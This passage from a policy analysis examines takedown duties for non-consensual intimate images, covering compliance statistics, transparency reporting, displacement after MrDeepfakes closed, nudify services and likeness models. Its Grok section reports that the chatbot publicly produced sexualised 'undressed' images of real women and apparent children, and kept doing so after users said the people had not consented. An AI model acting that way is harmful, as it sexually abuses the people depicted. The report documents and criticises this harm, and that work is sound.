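| All intimate images on the service removed within 48 hours | 560 ÷ 2,700 | 21% |

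The 80% figure comes closest to measuring compliance with the Take It Down Act, because the Act requires removal only for valid requests. But the platform decides which requests are valid. If it wrongly rejected 100 of the 250 reports it called incomplete, the correct figure would be 560 out of 800, or 70%. A platform can raise its published rate by rejecting more requests as invalid, and outsiders can't detect this unless it also publishes how many requests it rejected and why.

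Google's copyright figures show the same effect. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed about five billion removal requests in 2025. Roughly 35% were for addresses not in Google's index, 8% repeated earlier requests, and Google took no action on 3%. If Google delisted all the rest, it delisted 54% of everything reported, but about 95% of the addresses that were in its index and had not been reported before. Both figures are correct, though the lower one may be unfair to Google, which also blocks the unindexed addresses from appearing in future results.

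Average removal times can be similarly misleading, because they leave out images that stay online. A platform that ignored half of its reports could still look prompt if it published only its average. In the Michigan experiment, X's average was 20.3 hours, well inside the 48 hours that the Act now allows, but that figure excludes the 25 images that X ignored.

The share of images removed also differs from the share of victims whose reported images are all removed. If a host removes 90% of reported images, each independently of the others, a woman who reports ten has only about a 35% chance of having them all removed. For many victims, the harm continues if even one image stays up.

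Public bodies' statistics have these gaps too. South Korea's victim support centre counted roughly 30 deletions in 2024 for each person it helped. That shows how much work the centre does, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed requests and reappearing images. The Revenge Porn Helpline's 90% is a success rate, but it covers only images reported to the helpline. Many victims never contact such a service, and staff may know which sites are likely to respond.

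### What platforms have to publish

Because the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests, Harlan and colleagues warn that it will be hard to assess the scale of the problem on each platform. On the day enforcement began, Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, called on platforms to add the figures to their regular transparency reports voluntarily, and thought the end of 2026 a reasonable deadline. Its list includes:

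- the number of requests, and the shares accepted and rejected
- the number of people whom the requests concerned, and how many were minors
- the average time to removal
- the number of images that the platform later restored
- the companies that sent requests on victims' behalf, and how many each sent

Some of these figures would help to answer critics as well as victims. If platforms restored many images after uploaders complained, that would be evidence of false or mistaken requests, although a platform with no appeals process would report few restorations however many requests were wrong. Techdirt also asks platforms to explain how they count a request that falls under several laws. A teenager's nude selfie could be counted under the Take It Down Act, child sexual abuse material, copyright and breaches of the platform's rules. Two platforms that handled identical requests could therefore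 report very different totals.

No platform's figures on requests under the Act appear to be public so far, though platforms do publish other figures of their own choosing. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it removed over 344,000 advertisements for nudify apps from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026. This could mean that Meta catches nearly all such advertisements or that it accepts huge numbers of them in the first place. Telling which is true would require knowing how many ran without being caught.

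Complaints to the FTC could in principle fill part of the gap, but no total seems to be public. Totals for each platform would help identify those that draw many complaints for their size. They would not show the number of violations, since some complaints will concern invalid requests and many victims will never complain.

European law requires much more. Under the Digital Services Act, all but small hosts must publish a report at least once a year giving the number of notices they received, sorted by type of alleged illegality, the action they took and the median time they needed. For example, Automattic, which owns Tumblr, gives the median hours it took to confirm receipt of reported content and act on it in *Government Information Requests*. A median is harder to distort than an average, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. A platform with a median of five hours could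 have left a tenth of the reported images online for a month. Platforms also count differently, because one notice may cover several items and several notices may concern one item.

Online platforms above that size must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict something, and the Commission puts these statements, without personal data, in a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counted 184 million statements from Facebook, 169 million from Pinterest and 53 million from Instagram in the data it examined. That is about two statements per monthly user for Pinterest and 0.18 for Instagram. The companies moderate different kinds of content and may divide their decisions into statements differently, so Pinterest probably does not have eleven times as much harmful material per user.

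For intimate images, the database has four serious limitations:

- **Labels.** *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains that a platform must choose one of 17 broad categories, while a more specific description is optional. It also cites research in which over 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms, not on the law. A fake nude may therefore appear as a breach of house rules in a category that contains many other things.
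- **Refusals.** The database contains decisions to restrict content. If a platform receives a request and leaves the image up, there is no statement to count.
- **The start of the clock.** Researchers usually measure delay from the date on which someone posted the content. Removal duties run from the victim's request, which might come months later.
- **Hours.** As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, the database gives the date on which a decision took effect but no time. An image that went up on a Monday and came down on the Wednesday could have been online for anything from 24 to 72 hours.

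Platforms' transparency reports also conflict with their entries in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes research comparing the two. In their transparency reports, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but they marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. If the records conflict on something so basic, figures on response times need outside checking too.

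The database is still useful for studying how long illegal content in general stays up. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) took delays for TikTok and Facebook from it and simulated how content spreads through a network. Removal in less than nine hours on average eliminated at least 95% of the illegal content and of people's exposure to it, while removal in a day on average reduced exposure by only about 60%. The simulation covered illegal content in general, not intimate images specifically, but the results suggest that a host could answer every request on time after much of the audience had already seen the picture.

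India requires its largest platforms to publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the action they take. South Korea requires larger services to report each year on how they handle illegally filmed material. In the UK, Ofcom must demand annual transparency reports from certain registered services, most of them large, and decides what the reports must contain. It could ask for the number of valid takedown reports, the number refused, the time each removal took and the share of images that were synthetic, which would make it possible to check compliance with the 48-hour duty. Most small forums would not have to provide this information, though Li and colleagues found that private images were most often on smaller sites.

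## What removal achieves when images can be made again

If someone keeps making new fake nudes of a woman, a host could meet every removal deadline and still not rid her of them, because the digital fingerprints of the deleted images would rarely match the new ones. How much removal helps her depends on how fast people post new images, how long each one stays up and how soon viewers see it.

### How many images are online at once

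The number of images online at any moment equals the number people post each day multiplied by the average number of days an image stays up. This is Little's law, from queueing theory, and it holds as long as both figures are roughly steady. Suppose people post 100 fakes a day, victims take an average of five days to find each one, and hosts use the full two days that American and British law allow for removal. Each image then stays up for an average of seven days, so 700 are online at once.

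| Change | Posted per day | Days until the victim finds it | Days from request to removal | Online at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 2 | 700 |
| Halve the legal deadline | 100 | 5 | 1 | 600 |
| Halve production | 50 | 5 | 2 | 350 |
| Find images in one day | 100 | 1 | 2 | 300 |

Halving the deadline achieves the least because five of an image's seven days online pass before the deadline starts. Even if hosts deleted every image the moment a request arrived, 500 would still be online. Victims would also still have to send 100 requests a day unless fewer images were produced.

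Removing images makes a much bigger difference than removing them quickly. If people posted 100 images a day and nobody removed any, 36,500 would be online after a year. Removing each image after seven days would keep the number at 700, about 2% of that, even if people replaced every deleted image.

That result assumes that victims find every image. If they never find 10% of the images, 3,650 of those missed images will be online after a year, along with 630 others that are waiting to be found or removed. Halving the deadline would then reduce the total of about 4,300 by 90.

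The five days are invented, but the little evidence available suggests that most of the delay does come before the request. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the EU's database of moderation decisions to estimate how long illegal content stayed online in 2024, counting from the day it was posted. For 12,271 non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, the expected delay was six days. But most large platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after being notified.

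Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because the six days is an estimated average and the 24 hours is a median for all kinds of content. The six days is also optimistic, because Truong and colleagues fitted a curve that gives little weight to the few items that stayed up for a very long time. Of the five platforms they studied, only TikTok labelled enough of its decisions for them to study intimate images separately, and it was also the fastest. For illegal content of all kinds, the expected delay was 31 days on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 136 on Snapchat.

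### When people look at an image

Counting images treats one that nobody opens the same as one that a whole school passes around. Weighting them by views changes the result considerably. If an image's daily views halve every day, about 99% of the views it would get without removal have already happened by day seven, when the host removes it in the illustration. If daily views halve only every 30 days, the figure is about 15%. The share of views that have happened by day *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the number of days it takes for daily views to halve.

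| When the host removes the image | Views already made, if viewing halves every day | Views already made, if viewing halves every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 (found on day 5, two-day deadline) | 99% | 15% |
| Day 6 (found on day 5, one-day deadline) | 98% | 13% |
| Day 3 (found on day 1, two-day deadline) | 88% | 7% |

Social media posts mostly resemble the middle column, and some fade much faster. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 posts on Twitter, now X, over eleven hours and again after a day. The median post received half of its first day's views within about 80 minutes. If viewing kept halving at that rate, almost two-thirds of the views would happen within the two hours India allows for removal after a complaint, even if the victim complained at the moment of posting.

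Real views do not stop that abruptly. Pfeffer and colleagues calculated each half-life from views in the first 24 hours only, and in their larger sample about a third of posts gained more than 10% in views over the next two days. They also sampled posts at random, and most had tiny audiences. Nobody seems to have measured half-lives for intimate images, which people may seek out for longer than ordinary posts.

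Videos keep drawing views for longer on sites that people search. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), a study of attention to controversial topics on YouTube and Twitter, reports that a video's daily views rarely fell to zero within 120 days, while posts about it stopped much sooner. A fake nude on a pornography site, under a title that includes the woman's name, probably behaves more like the YouTube video. It may get only a few views a day, but they can continue for years. Some may come from the people whose opinion matters most to her.

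A removal duty therefore helps most with lasting, searchable images. If an image's daily views halve every 30 days, removal on day seven prevents 85% of the views it would otherwise get. Cutting the deadline from two days to one prevents only two more percentage points, so a two-day deadline that hosts reliably meet does far more good than a one-day deadline they often miss. For a post whose views fade within a day, removal on day seven prevents almost nothing.

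The length of the deadline matters most when the victim learns of a fast-spreading image almost at once, perhaps because a friend sends it to her. If she reports it within minutes and the rate of viewing halves each day, removal after one day comes after 50% of the views, and removal after two days comes after 75%. Hosts could prevent more views by hiding a reported image while they decide whether to remove it, and Truong and colleagues suggest something similar for doubtful content. Hiding is easy to reverse, so mistakenly hiding a lawful image would harm its owner less than mistakenly deleting it.

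*Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content?* (Rizoiu and Schneider, 2023) is more optimistic about quick removal on fast platforms. In its model, a harmful post prompts others to post similar material, called "offspring". Removing the post 24 hours after publication could still prevent up to half of them, even on a platform like X. This is a good reason to remove an image that has already had most of its views, because people can still copy it and post it elsewhere. But the 24 hours start when the post is published, not when a victim reports it, so much of that benefit is gone if she takes five days to find it.

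### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In these calculations, the number of new images stays the same whatever hosts do. Supporters of the new laws hope the number will fall, because people who expect punishment or deletion may not bother to post. The best test of this so far covers the days around the US Take It Down Act's passage through Congress.

Until May 2025, MrDeepfakes was the most prominent site for sexual deepfakes. People watched, bought and sold videos there, mainly of famous women (*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, 2024). On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes closed. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), its operators wrote on the homepage that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently, that they had lost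 data and that they would not relaunch. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the provider to withdraw.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one because they came so close together, and asked whether people then posted fewer fakes on three other sites. They leave two unnamed to avoid sending visitors there: Site A, a large forum with a section reserved for fakes, and Site B, an image-sharing site where uploaders tag their pictures by type. The third is a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the event.

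These sites might have grown even without the event, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a method called synthetic control instead of comparing activity before and after. For each section that hosted fakes, they calculated a weighted mix of the same site's sections for other sexual material, say 40% of one and 60% of another, whose weekly activity had closely matched that of the fakes section before the event. The mix's later activity served as a forecast of the fakes section's activity without the event. The estimated effect is the gap between that forecast and the actual figures.

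They checked each result with placebo tests. They pretended that the event had hit each of the other sections, built a mix for each, and measured how far the section differed from its forecast afterwards, relative to how far it had differed before. If many unaffected sections differ as much as the fakes section by this measure, its gap could easily be chance. The p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections in the test, so ranking first of 27 gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

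| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, tagged "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, tagged "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
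| Site B, tagged "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, tagged "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases were large on two of the sites. Site A's fakes section received about 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so the increase of 737 was roughly half its normal activity. The gap was about a third on 4chan and closer to a ninth on site B, where the changes for the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags could well be due to chance. The 4chan board ranked first in its test, but with only ten boards the lowest possible p-value was 0.100, so the test was too small to give strong evidence.

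The researchers conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it. The claim that activity was not suppressed is well supported, since no section showed a statistically significant fall. It is much less certain that the vote and closure caused the increases.

On site A, activity began to pull away from the forecast in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to 16 March, the UK's deadline for online services to assess the risk of illegal content, and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. Users might have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or doing neither. On site B, posts tagged "AI-generated" dipped slightly until mid-June, then rose sharply. That tag covers anything people make with AI, presumably including pictures of people who don't exist, and some uploaders may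 have changed the tags they used. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its "after" period began just as users were coming back.

Image generators also improved and spread throughout 2025. This would raise activity in sections devoted to fakes but not in sections for material such as amateur photographs, so it could produce the same gaps even if the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes had no effect. The placebo tests can't exclude this explanation, because none of the comparison sections depended on AI.

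MrDeepfakes was also too small to account for the increases alone. Over its seven years, 1,880 contributors made 48,734 posts, or about 130 a week. Over the 23 weeks, Site A alone gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors than forecast. Some may have been counted twice, because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as new, and some may have watched MrDeepfakes without posting. Even so, new demand probably explains more of the growth than migration does.

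The study tests the effects of a political signal and the loss of one large site, not the effects of removal duties. Its data end on 30 September 2025, more than seven months before American platforms had to answer removal requests, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that the three sites were taking fakes down. The Act's criminal provisions were in force for most of the period after the event, but courts had not yet convicted anyone under them, which weakened any deterrent. A similar study of the months since May 2026, during which federal authorities also seized two large domains, would be much more informative.

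Takedown rules might still have little effect on Site A and 4chan. Site A offers no way to request removal. On 4chan, posts disappear by themselves within days, often before anyone could process a request. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads on the request board and classed 86.1% as requests for fakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Someone who gets the picture he asked for can save it before the thread disappears, so on a board like this only fewer requests and fewer people willing to make the images would help.

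### Where people went after earlier closures

MrDeepfakes itself grew out of an earlier ban. Reddit removed its original deepfakes community in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes opened eight days later. This is the usual example of displacement, in which an activity moves to other sites after one closes, but the displacement was far from complete. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that the MrDeepfakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, roughly 9.5% of the Reddit community's activity in its peak month, January 2018.

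That figure makes the ban look more successful than it probably was. The researchers counted the discussion forum but not the videos, which were the site's main purpose. The Reddit community was also only about two months old and still a novelty, so many members might have lost interest anyway. Others had gone to chat groups that the study did not measure. Still, a community that moves to an obscure site probably loses many people who had come across it by accident. But the users who remained were more determined. Timmerman and colleagues found that many users thought MrDeepfakes was the only place left to them, and that repeated bans had made the community more suspicious of outsiders.

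A better measurement of displacement comes from a very different market, sex advertising in the United States. In spring 2018 Congress withdrew Section 230's immunity from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. In the space of two weeks, Craigslist closed its personal ads and the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 American cities, reasoning that any effect should be greatest where people had used the two sites most.

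After the closures, advertisements and visits fell immediately but recovered to near their earlier level within six months. By the seventh month, other sites had gained 0.73 advertisements for every one that the closures eliminated in a city, and about three-quarters of this growth was on sites outside American jurisdiction. Zeng and colleagues found no effect on recorded sex trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women.

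People who sell sex have a strong reason to find a new site quickly, because their income depends on it. Someone who posts fakes for free may be less persistent, but he also loses less by moving, since a new forum is free to join and he has no customers to win back. The move offshore is the more worrying part of the comparison, because the FTC cannot reach a forum that has left the country.

Zeng and colleagues also reviewed research on film piracy and illegal drugs, where results depended on how widely the authorities acted. Closing or blocking one or two big sites mostly sent people to others. Disrupting many sites or sellers reduced the activity itself in several studies, because some people gave up when finding a replacement became tedious. The closure of MrDeepfakes is comparable to the smaller interventions. Zeng and colleagues think internet providers should block many foreign sites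 at once, as they already do for piracy in some countries, but caution that nobody knows whether this would work as well against sex trafficking.

A large host can also lose viewers by deleting material in bulk. In December 2020, after Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its payments over reports of underage and non-consensual material, Pornhub, the largest adult site, removed every video from unverified users. Axios' *Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle* (2020) put the number at up to 10 million. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues estimate in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* that the site lost 80% of its videos and, within a month, 41% of its traffic, much of which went to competing sites. The study did not measure what happened to the victims. If a video exists on only one site, deleting it there removes it entirely, even if the site's viewers go elsewhere.

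### What removal is worth to a victim

All of this evidence concerns totals, but a victim wants her own picture gone, and removing it still has value to her when people are posting fakes of someone else. For many victims the supply of images is also small. A former boyfriend or a classmate may make two or three and then stop out of boredom or shame, or after the police visit, and once a host has removed those there may be none left.

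Suppose a man posts one fake intimate image of a woman he knows, and the host removes it after seven days. An employer who looks her up on a random day in the following year has about a 2% chance of looking while it is up. Without removal, the image would be up all year. Now suppose the man posts a new image every week, and the host removes each one after seven days. One image is online at any given time, instead of the 52 that would have accumulated by the end of the year. Removal has cut the number online at the end of the year by 98%, but it has barely changed the employer's chance of finding one, because there is still one online whenever the employer looks.

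In this second case, shortening the deadline to one day would leave an image online six days out of seven. If she also found each image within a day of its posting, that would fall to two days out of seven, but she would have to search every day and send 52 requests a year. Stopping the man would help her far more than any deadline, and if she can identify him, criminal law or a court order is the obvious way to do it.

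Strangers who make images of a well-known woman are much harder to stop. Hawkins found that people had downloaded models built to reproduce particular individuals almost 15 million times, and each copy can produce any number of pictures. Removing the pictures doesn't remove those copies. A famous woman's situation is therefore closer to the illustration with 100 new images a day, although her employer and friends are more likely to assume that such a picture is fake.

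Some indirect evidence supports the claim that removal reduces casual exposure. Many viewers of these images probably won't go to much trouble to find one. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses a panel of about 550,000 internet users to study what viewers of pornography did when American states began to require age checks. The largest site blocked visitors from most of these states, while other big sites ignored the law. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading adult sites, 50 had been on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, 30 continued through VPNs, which hide a user's location, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law, and 10 stopped.

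Most viewers therefore got around the restriction, but they hardly moved to sites outside the 25 most popular. If viewers of fakes behave the same way, an image that survives only on an obscure forum will reach far fewer people than one on a large platform, even if determined users can still find it. This inference is uncertain because the panel did not include private browsing, and people had no need to look for obscure sites when some of the biggest remained open. Someone who wants a picture of a particular colleague may also search harder than someone who wants pornography in general, because no substitute will do.

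No published study appears to compare the work, schooling and mental health of victims whose images came down quickly with those of similar victims whose images stayed up. Helplines and the South Korean support centre deal with both groups every year and could run such a study with victims' consent. It would need to account for some victims facing more persistent offenders or less cooperative hosts than others, since a woman whose abuser chooses a forum like site A may be worse off for reasons unrelated to removal.

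Displacement can also make things worse for the woman in the picture. If a large platform deletes it and the man who posted it moves to a forum that ignores requests, fewer strangers will see it, but it may stay up for years. She probably still gains overall, because the people she knows are far more likely to use the large platform. She gains more if search engines also delist the forum's page. Removal duties on platforms and search engines don't stop the man from sending the link to her family himself.

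## Where the images are made

Removal duties begin once an image is already on a host. The software that made it is usually a general chatbot or image service run by a single company, a nudify service, or a downloadable model that someone has adapted to one person's likeness. A regulator who wants fewer new images needs to find someone who can still change the software after people have started using it. A chatbot company can change its software for every user at once, but nobody can change every copy of a model that thousands of people have already copied.

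### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Grok runs on computers that xAI controls, so the company could have switched off image editing at any time. It had also been warned. Ding and colleagues cite a 404 Media report of May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies on X. That year RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, warned that Grok's "spicy" video setting would lead to abuse.

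Misuse grew sharply in late December, once Grok could edit photographs and users began replying to women's posts with requests to undress the women pictured. On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*.

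X at first put the responsibility on users. Its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X referred the BBC to that statement when the British regulator stepped in, according to *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026).

On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Free users could still make the images on Grok's website, in its mobile app and elsewhere on X, because the same model served all of them. A week later, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X had promised to stop Grok from "undressing" real people wherever this was illegal. But according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised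 images of people on request, even when users told it those people had not consented.

A company that can change its product in a day may still lack the staff or the will to do it well. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

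### How many images Grok made

xAI has the logs and could publish an exact count, but outsiders have had to estimate. The research group AI Forensics started from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, as Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh supplied a count to Bloomberg, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the largest total. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after X had announced its limits.

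| Who estimated | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Classified about 20,000 images that Grok had made | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Counted the images Grok's account posted on X | About 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Classified a random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and scaled up | About 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of which appeared to show children |
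| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Classified the images in about 50,000 public conversations | About 3% were sexualised images of real people made without consent |

Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, well above Oh's 6,700. Oh measured only one day, and she and the Center used separate definitions of "sexualised". The Center also didn't look at users' prompts, so its total includes images of invented people and of users who requested pictures of themselves. One woman may also appear in many pictures, so the number of victims could be far below three million.

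The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle describes it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

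The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't show how well X's changes worked. AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal clothing, including fictional characters and people already wearing little in the original photograph. Fontana and colleagues counted only real people sexualised without their consent. Misuse probably did fall, since X had restricted the tool and the trend had passed, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

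### What regulators and courts have done

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The investigation concerns whether X, as a host, assessed the risk of such images spreading and took them down quickly. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act leaves most one-to-one chatbot output unregulated. If such an image is pornographic, the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom's powers over the same image therefore depend on whether it appeared in a public reply or a private chat.

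Data protection law covers more of the process. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining how xAI developed Grok and how people used it, including whether the company had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Three days later it became a crime in the UK to create such an image of an adult or to ask for one, so users can now face prosecution even if nobody publishes the result.

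According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. By October, they had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X. This problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due this year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before reaching a decision.

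The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. The main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must look for such risks without waiting for a complaint. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The case was still pending on 3 December.

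Vergnolle uses this to question whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools, which took effect the same week, before it had enforced its existing rules. The argument is strong for X, because Grok is either part of X's service or closely tied to it, and a proper risk assessment in 2025 would have had to consider image editing. It is weaker for other sources of these images, because neither a nudify site with a few thousand European visitors nor a person who uploads an AI model that generates images of a colleague has a duty to assess systemic risks.

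In the United States, victims have taken the lead by filing lawsuits. The woman from South Carolina became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against xAI, filed in a federal court in California on 23 January. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI wants the case paused and moved to Texas. xAI also opposed the plaintiffs' request to remain anonymous, but a judge sided with them on 30 July, according to Mealey's (2026) in *Grok Deepfake Plaintiffs May Proceed Anonymously, Judge Says*. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that they say Grok made from their photographs. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January.

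Miller (2026) notes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the teenagers' case could test the limits of Section 230. The immunity covers only content that someone else supplied, and xAI can argue that the user supplied both the photograph and the instruction. The plaintiffs can answer that Grok, not the user, produced the fabricated body, which is the harmful part. Section 230 was written for the arrangement on an ordinary social network, where the uploader and the host are different parties, but here one company generated the image and a closely connected one published it.

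In her suit, the commentator Ashley St. Clair tries to avoid the question by treating Grok as a defective product, for which a manufacturer can be liable without proof of negligence. Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review describes this as a possible new way to hold companies that offer generative AI liable. She would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product and that Grok's design was unsafe. By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether xAI is liable for the images. The federal removal duty did not yet apply during the worst weeks.

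### Nudify services

Nudify services do the most visible damage in schools. According to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported since 2023 that students used such tools on classmates, with at least 600 victims, counting only incidents that became public. One North American case accounts for more than 60 of the victims.

An operator of this kind is much harder to regulate than xAI. Many operators hide their identity or work abroad, and the FTC did not publicly name the 12 companies it wrote to in May. Ding and colleagues add that nudify services rarely disclose which image model they use. A regulator who catches an operator may therefore still be unable to identify the model's provider.

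Commercial nudify services are vulnerable because they need customers. Medeiros and colleagues studied 78,308 posts and comments from June to November 2025 in six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual material. They found 3,683 that mentioned at least one of 54 such services. Of these posts and comments, two-thirds contained a referral link and only one mentioned consent. The services give users credits when someone they referred makes a purchase, so customers do much of the advertising.

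Banning individual advertisers would achieve little, because most posted links only a few times, and even the ten most active each did so on fewer than 15 of the 165 days. The rewards for referrals matter more. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned service changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits from accounts. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. This was a single service with no comparison group, and some users moved to competitors, but the drop suggests that a rule against rewarding referrals would remove much of the reason to post the links.

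### Models of one person

A likeness model is a small add-on to an open-weight image model. The underlying model can already draw people, and the add-on makes it draw one particular person. Hawkins found that by December 2024, Civitai, a website where people share image models, offered 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times in just over two years.

The finding that 96% depict women comes from a smaller group of models. Hawkins sorted 15,349 models from two popular families, on Civitai and the general repository Hugging Face, by reading their names and descriptions. About 2,080 of them were meant to reproduce real people, and 96% of those showed women. Hawkins judged gender from the person's name, but the imbalance is far too large for errors in those judgments to explain.

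It is less certain how many of these models people used to make intimate images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and well under 1% as nude or explicit. But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit tags. A model of an actress can also draw her clothed or naked, whatever its tags. Download counts don't measure how many images people made either, since some people may never use the file.

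The supply was too dispersed for a regulator to control by pursuing the most popular models or the busiest uploader. The 100 most popular models accounted for just under 10% of downloads. The busiest uploader had contributed 975 models, less than 3% of the total, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. Civitai was a much better target because it hosted nearly all the models Hawkins found.

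At the time, Civitai let uploaders offer a model of a real woman as long as the sample images weren't suggestive. In April 2025 it changed its terms to prohibit any content based on the likeness of a real person, living or dead, in any context, and in May it removed such models. According to 404 Media, payment companies had been pressuring the site.

Ding and colleagues cite a 404 Media report that users soon copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose rules already required the consent of the people shown. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins counted on Civitai, and the true share is probably lower because uploaders were adding over 2,000 a month when the count ended. The ban could not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

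Medeiros and colleagues also collected 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion about making fakes, to see where users went next. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the researchers suggest that Civitai's removals may have displaced the trade to 4chan. The data cannot settle this because collection began on 9 June, after the removals, so there is no earlier level for comparison. The posts do show that the ban inconvenienced some users. One complained of being unable to find models of two famous women since the ban, and the shared guides that the researchers examined linked to only 156 models, depicting 141 women and no men.

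A forum can also replace lost files by teaching people to make new ones. Users asked for an image 17,702 times, and the researchers found a reply with a picture or a tool in only 62 cases. Their software missed some replies, but most people who wanted a fake evidently had to pay for it or learn to make it. Of the 71 named users who began by doing something else and later posted their own fakes, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions. This doesn't prove that the instructions led them to make fakes, since people who want to learn seek out teachers. The figures also cover only named users, who write fewer than 5% of the posts. One poster claimed to have made a model of every girl he knew. No website hosts those models, so nobody can ask a site to remove them.

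### The companies the trade depends on

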